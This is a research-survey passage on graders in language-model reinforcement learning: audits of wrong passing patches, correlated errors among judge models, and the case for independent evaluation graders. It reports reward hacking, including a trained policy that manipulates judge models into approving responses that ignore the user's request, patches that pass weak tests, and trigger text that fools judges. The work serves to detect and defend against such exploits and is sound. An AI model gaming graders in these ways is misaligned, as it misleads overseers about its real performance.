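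If the graders share a flaw, they disagree on only 10 of the wrong passes. The same method would then give 60.4%, and the labels would not reveal the problem. Medical researchers have had the same problem with discrepancy analysis, which gives a further test only to patients whose results on two tests conflict. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against it because its estimates are biased.

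The solution is to also label a random sample of the responses on which the graders agree, and to weight each group by its size. If the checkers looked at 100 of the 546 responses that both graders accepted, they would find about 16 wrong.

When the graders disagree, the training grader may be right. In Rajan's audit of training data, some patches differed from the gold patch on a case in the issue, but the main review judged only about a third of them to be wrong fixes. Somebody still has to decide which grader is right. People make mistakes too, particularly with long proofs and large code patches, so it is worth having two people judge some of the same responses.

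### New tests for every passing run

Checking code by hand is slow, so *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for wrong passes. It audited 4,487 passing runs from five coding benchmarks, using agents built on recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

For each run, a language-model agent splits the task description into requirements, looks for any that the patch may violate, and writes tests for them. A test can count against the patch only if the reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent then rejects tests that check for anything beyond the task's requirements.

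One task was to record the image files belonging to each album in a music server's database. The benchmark's test checked only that the program could find an image called "cover.jpg". One patch passed this test without creating the database column needed to store the result. It failed TestJack's new test, which checked for the column.

TestJack refuted 1,545 of the 4,487 passing runs (34.4%), which lowered the success rate over all 8,862 runs from 50.6% to 33.2%. The refuted share ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, although the latter figure comes from only 28 passing runs on two tasks. On DeepSWE, whose tests were written specifically to avoid such gaps, the share was 43.5%, and the benchmark accounted for 1,240 of the refutations.

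The DeepSWE figure is hard to reconcile with Rajan's estimate that fewer than 1% of passing patches there were wrong. Yao and colleagues may be applying a stricter standard, since they search each patch for any violated requirement, including requirements the task only implies. Language models made the final judgments in both audits. Without human labels for a random sample, it isn't clear which figure is more accurate.

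Implied requirements are especially difficult to judge. In one task, a monitoring tool counts successful checks after a failure, but the description did not say when the counter should return to zero. The reference solution reset it before reporting a recovery, but none of the seven passing patches did. TestJack excuses a patch for missing an unstated requirement if most of the models also missed it. This avoids penalising reasonable interpretations, but it may excuse real faults. Yao and colleagues note that test-based rewards give no credit for behaviour that the tests don't check, so many models may have learned to skip the same things.

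TestJack needs a correct reference solution, because it discards any valid test that the reference fails. It also checks only patches that passed the benchmark, so it can lower a score but can't restore credit to a correct patch that the benchmark rejected. The audit covers finished models and does not compare results before and after training, so the 34.4% figure can't show that training made the problem worse. It shows only that the benchmarks accept many patches that TestJack marks as wrong.

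A cheaper version audits up to three runs per task in depth and applies the resulting tests to the rest. On three of the benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the full audit's refutations at 15.4% of the cost, or about $4,000. But the full audit confirmed only 49.2% of the cheaper version's refutations, mainly because reusing a test spreads any ambiguity in the task to every run. The cheaper version is better for choosing which runs people should read than for correcting a score.

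Examining actual responses made a large difference. When the agent wrote new tests from the task, the existing tests and the reference solution, without seeing any runs, it found only 13.4% of the full audit's refutations. To check a training gain with such an audit, a team would need to audit passes from before and after training and have people check a sample of the failures.

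## Should evaluation use an independent grader, and what makes one independent?

A second grader can expose a false gain only if it rejects the wrong answers that the policy has learned to get past the first. Choosing a different program or a judge model from another company doesn't guarantee that. There is still a good case for a second evaluation grader if researchers report its scores alongside the standard grader's and somebody reads a sample of the responses.

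### What researchers have asked for

The most detailed proposal is the reporting protocol at the end of Gupta and Joshi's survey, from October 2026. On grading, it asks researchers to report:

- the training grader's name, version and extraction settings, and separately the evaluation grader
- the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own responses, at the start and end of training
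- for judge models, the results of deliberate attempts to fool them
- a trusted reward, logged beside the training reward
- scores from the final checkpoint as well as the best one
- control runs that reward random responses or correct formatting
- the individual verdicts and the code

Logging a trusted reward requires a second grader, and measuring error rates requires either a second grader or human labels. Under the protocol, a team may still publish scores from its training grader, as long as it discloses this.

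Other proposals are less strict and do not call for a grader that played no part in training. Zhou, in *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, wants researchers to disclose the prompt, extraction method, comparison method and library version, and to apply one fixed grader to every row of a comparison. Li and colleagues, in their primer on reasoning data, would also have them disclose the rule for filtering responses. If the fixed grader also supplied the reward, the trained model's score can include a false gain that the untrained model's score does not.

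Luo and colleagues re-graded some of their results with two more judge models. On their main measure, where lower is better, their method scored 0.46 with the original judge and 0.56 and 0.59 with the others. The three training methods they compared ranked in the same order under all three judges, even though the scores changed. They made this check to rule out systematic errors by a single judge, but it could not rule out an error common to all three.

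*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) describes a training system in which a judge model may never grade its own model's output. The judge must also have a precision of at least 0.9, meaning at least 90% of the responses it accepts are right.

The main experiments did not test that rule, because they needed no judge. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict what short Lua programs would print, and the Lua interpreter supplied the answers. A separate examiner program stored the exam, ran the models and returned only totals. Schröder describes the examiner as "independent of the learner, not of the authors". This separation kept the exam away from the learner, but the examiner's answers also came from the Lua interpreter, so it did not provide a second source of correct answers.

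### Independent graders fail on different responses

Two graders are independent here if their errors on the policy's responses coincide no more often than they would by chance. Separate authors, code or model families may make this more likely, but they don't ensure it.

Suppose two graders mark the same 1,000 wrong answers and each accepts 100 of them. If their errors are unrelated, the second grader accepts about 10% of the first one's mistakes, so both are wrong on about 10 answers. If they have nearly the same flaws, both might be wrong on 96. Each grader has a false-positive rate of 10% in either case, so you can't tell from those rates how much their errors overlap.

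A correlation coefficient r measures the overlap, from 0 when the errors coincide as often as chance predicts to 1 when they are identical. For two graders with the same false-positive rate a, the share of wrong answers that both accept is:

a² + r × a(1 − a)

With a = 0.1, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Wrong answers both accept, per 1,000 | First grader's 100 mistakes that the second rejects |
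|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.07 | 16 | 84 |
| 0.39 | 45 | 55 |
| 0.56 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 96 | 4 |

The three middle correlations are averages that researchers have measured between judge models, though on other tasks.

Training makes independence harder to establish in advance, because two graders that fail independently on ordinary responses can still fail together on the trained policy's responses. In the invented example from earlier, the training grader accepted 10 wrong responses before training and 96 afterwards, mostly because of one exploit. That exploit might have been so rare at first that no test on the early responses would have shown whether a second grader had the same flaw. By the end of training, the second grader's value depends almost entirely on whether it shares that flaw.

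### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. This is much more reliable than using a single program if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

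Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. They ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs on which two or more programs failed. The actual number was 1,255, and on some inputs eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected that some parts of a problem are harder, and that people working separately tend to make the same mistakes on those parts.

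Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The main result has held up in later studies. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents from five vendors, which wrote 69 versions in three programming languages. Shape of Code reports that more than one Pascal program failed on 426 of the inputs, when only 6 such inputs would have been expected if the programs had failed independently. The Python and Rust programs showed a similar excess.

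Graders have the same weakness if their developers work from the same answer key, notation rules or rubric. All 27 students used one specification, and people often suggest this caused some of their shared mistakes, though Shape of Code reports no known published study that tested the idea. Knight and Leveson also criticized two earlier experiments for counting an output as correct whenever two versions agreed. That method cannot detect an error that both versions make, and checking only the responses on which graders disagree has the same problem.

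### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap between nine judge models from seven families. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the most common answer from 100 people who had already judged each pair as correct.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

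k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas we would expect this less than once if the judges were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from two different companies. A rule like Schröder's may prevent a model from favouring its own work, but it leaves most of the overlap in judges' errors.

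Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a judge's "error" could be a reasonable minority view. But ambiguity can't explain everything, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. On a benchmark for choosing the better of two responses, they were worth 2.0. Kohli did not test responses from a policy trained against any of the judges.

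The errors of more accurate judges may overlap even more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. The judges picked the better response 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict.

Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap, a correlation of 0.07, between leading commercial judges and small open-weight ones. But the small judges were also much less accurate, at 66% on average compared with 89%. At those rates, a small judge and a leading one would disagree on about 35% of the pairs, and the leading judge would be right in more than four-fifths of those cases. A second grader has to be reasonably accurate as well as independent, or people will spend most of their time dismissing its mistakes.

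### When training fools the evaluation judge too

Keeping a judge out of the reward doesn't always protect it from exploitation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the reference judge for general requests such as essays. Smaller judges were trained on its scores for about 164,000 examples and then provided the rewards for training the policies. Finally, gpt-oss-120b evaluated those policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

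Some of the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first. Policies trained with these judges eventually earned close to the maximum reward, but their scores from the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, fell, which revealed the exploitation. Other judges had learned to reason by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. For policies trained with these judges, both scores rose, just as they would with real improvement.

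Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from one policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B and found the same manipulative pattern throughout. The policy had learned to persuade the judge that its response was good without doing what the user asked. They tried several changes to gpt-oss-120b's instructions, but it still failed to detect the pattern.

The two judges were not independent, since one had been trained to imitate the other. This seems to have mattered, because when Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the imitation step, the resulting policies did not fool gpt-oss-120b in the same way. But the manipulation also worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 chose the policy's creative writing over a baseline model's about 90% of the time, which ranked this small model above several much larger ones. The effect was weaker on harder prompts, where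 the policy scored 39.1%, and policies trained from two other models did not do as well on this benchmark.

A rising score from a second judge is therefore weaker evidence than a falling one. Gupta and Joshi list protecting the trusted grader as an open problem. In this case, the researchers found the exploit by reading the responses.

### Why not repair the shared grader?

The obvious response to a flawed grader is to fix it and keep using one grader, and such repairs often work well. Gupta and Joshi cite a project that hardened the graders for a set of tool-using tasks and cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate. In another study, researchers searched for short pieces of text that led a judge to accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. Across ten training runs, average false positives fell from 655 to 42.

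A fresh search, however, found new text that the repaired judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. Repairs remove only known flaws, so a team still needs a second grader to help find the others. After any repair, the team should also re-grade the untrained model's responses with the repaired grader, or the change of grader could look like a gain from training.

A team with a better grader should use it for training if the team has the resources. But the policy can then start learning to exploit that grader's flaws, so evaluation needs a different one.

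Using a good grader only occasionally is not enough either. Egashira and colleagues alternated the flawed grader with a perfect one in their arithmetic experiments. Gupta and Joshi report that using the perfect grader every ten steps let models that had levelled off early keep improving, though slowly. Preventing a collapse required using the perfect grader every two steps, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

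### The second grader makes mistakes too

A poor second grader can make a real gain look false. Gupta and Joshi found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. They also tested a language model as the grader, which rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

Suppose a model's true accuracy rises from 50% to 70% and both graders' error rates stay constant. The score identity gives these results:

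| Grader | Before training | After training | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 44.8% | 62.7% | 17.9 points |
| Language model | 58.7% | 68.7% | 10.0 points |

The checker's 17.9-point gain slightly understates the true gain, and the language model misses half of it. Someone who trusted the language model might therefore wrongly conclude that nearly half of the checker's gain was false. A smaller gain under a second grader is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the policy exploited the first grader.

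This is a good argument against replacing an accurate checker with a judge model, but a weaker one against using both. The judge can have a higher overall error rate and still be useful if it rejects the wrong answers that the checker accepts. Researchers should publish the two scores separately, because an average would hide the disagreement.

### Comparability and cost

A new evaluation grader makes a score harder to compare with older results. The simplest solution is to keep reporting the standard grader's scores and add the new grader's scores in a second column. This also satisfies Zhou's request for a fixed grader, as long as each column uses one grader throughout. Gupta and Joshi note that one training method received different scores in papers that used different evaluation graders, so published scores are already less comparable than they look. If researchers publish the models'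 responses, others can re-grade them with any grader they choose.

The extra compute a second grader needs is a more serious objection in training than in evaluation, which requires far fewer gradings. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the reasoning judge that supplied the reward used as many machines as the policy.

Logging a trusted reward throughout training costs more than grading a benchmark, but grading a sample at each checkpoint is enough to show whether the trusted reward and the training reward are diverging. Human time is likely to be the larger expense, especially for long proofs and code changes, so a team with little money could have people read only a small random sample.

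### When is a shared grader good enough?

Using the same grader for training and evaluation does little harm when the grader can hardly make a mistake. This is nearly true of whole-number answers, because there are few ways to write them, and Zhou's AIME scores changed little when Math-Verify replaced string matching. Luo and colleagues limited their maths training to problems with numerical answers to make automatic checking reliable.

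Using whole-number answers still leaves some problems. The grader has to find the answer, which Zhou's scorer A usually failed to do. If there are only a few possible answers, a model can also score well by guessing. And checking the answer doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound.

Schröder's Lua task is an even better candidate for sharing a grader between training and evaluation, because the interpreter's output is the correct answer by definition. But an exact grader still needs a fair set of problems, and the first exam didn't have one. It consisted of 889 programs whose output the untrained model had failed to predict when Schröder selected them, so the score was almost certain to rise. After one round of training, the number of correct answers rose from 12 to between 92 and 131. On a fresh exam of 2,340 programs, chosen without regard to the model's failures, the same round raised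 the average score only from 8.3% to 8.7%. Later rounds produced real gains, reaching 16.7%.

Even in formal proof checking, which looks like the ideal case for a shared grader, the grader can accept a proof of the wrong statement. A model writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which somebody first has to translate from the original problem. Suppose a translator means to write "n is greater than 2" but accidentally adds "and n is less than 2". No number meets both conditions, so every claim about such numbers is trivially true, and the kernel will rightly accept a proof that they are all odd.

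Such errors are common enough to affect scores. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. Some statements were trivially true, which raises scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowers them. They also cite a system that automatically translates a model's answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Roughly one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong (84.5% precision).

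A second proof checker would not catch a mistake in translating the problem into a formal statement, because it would receive the same faulty statement. Someone independent has to compare the formal statement with the original problem before the proof is checked.
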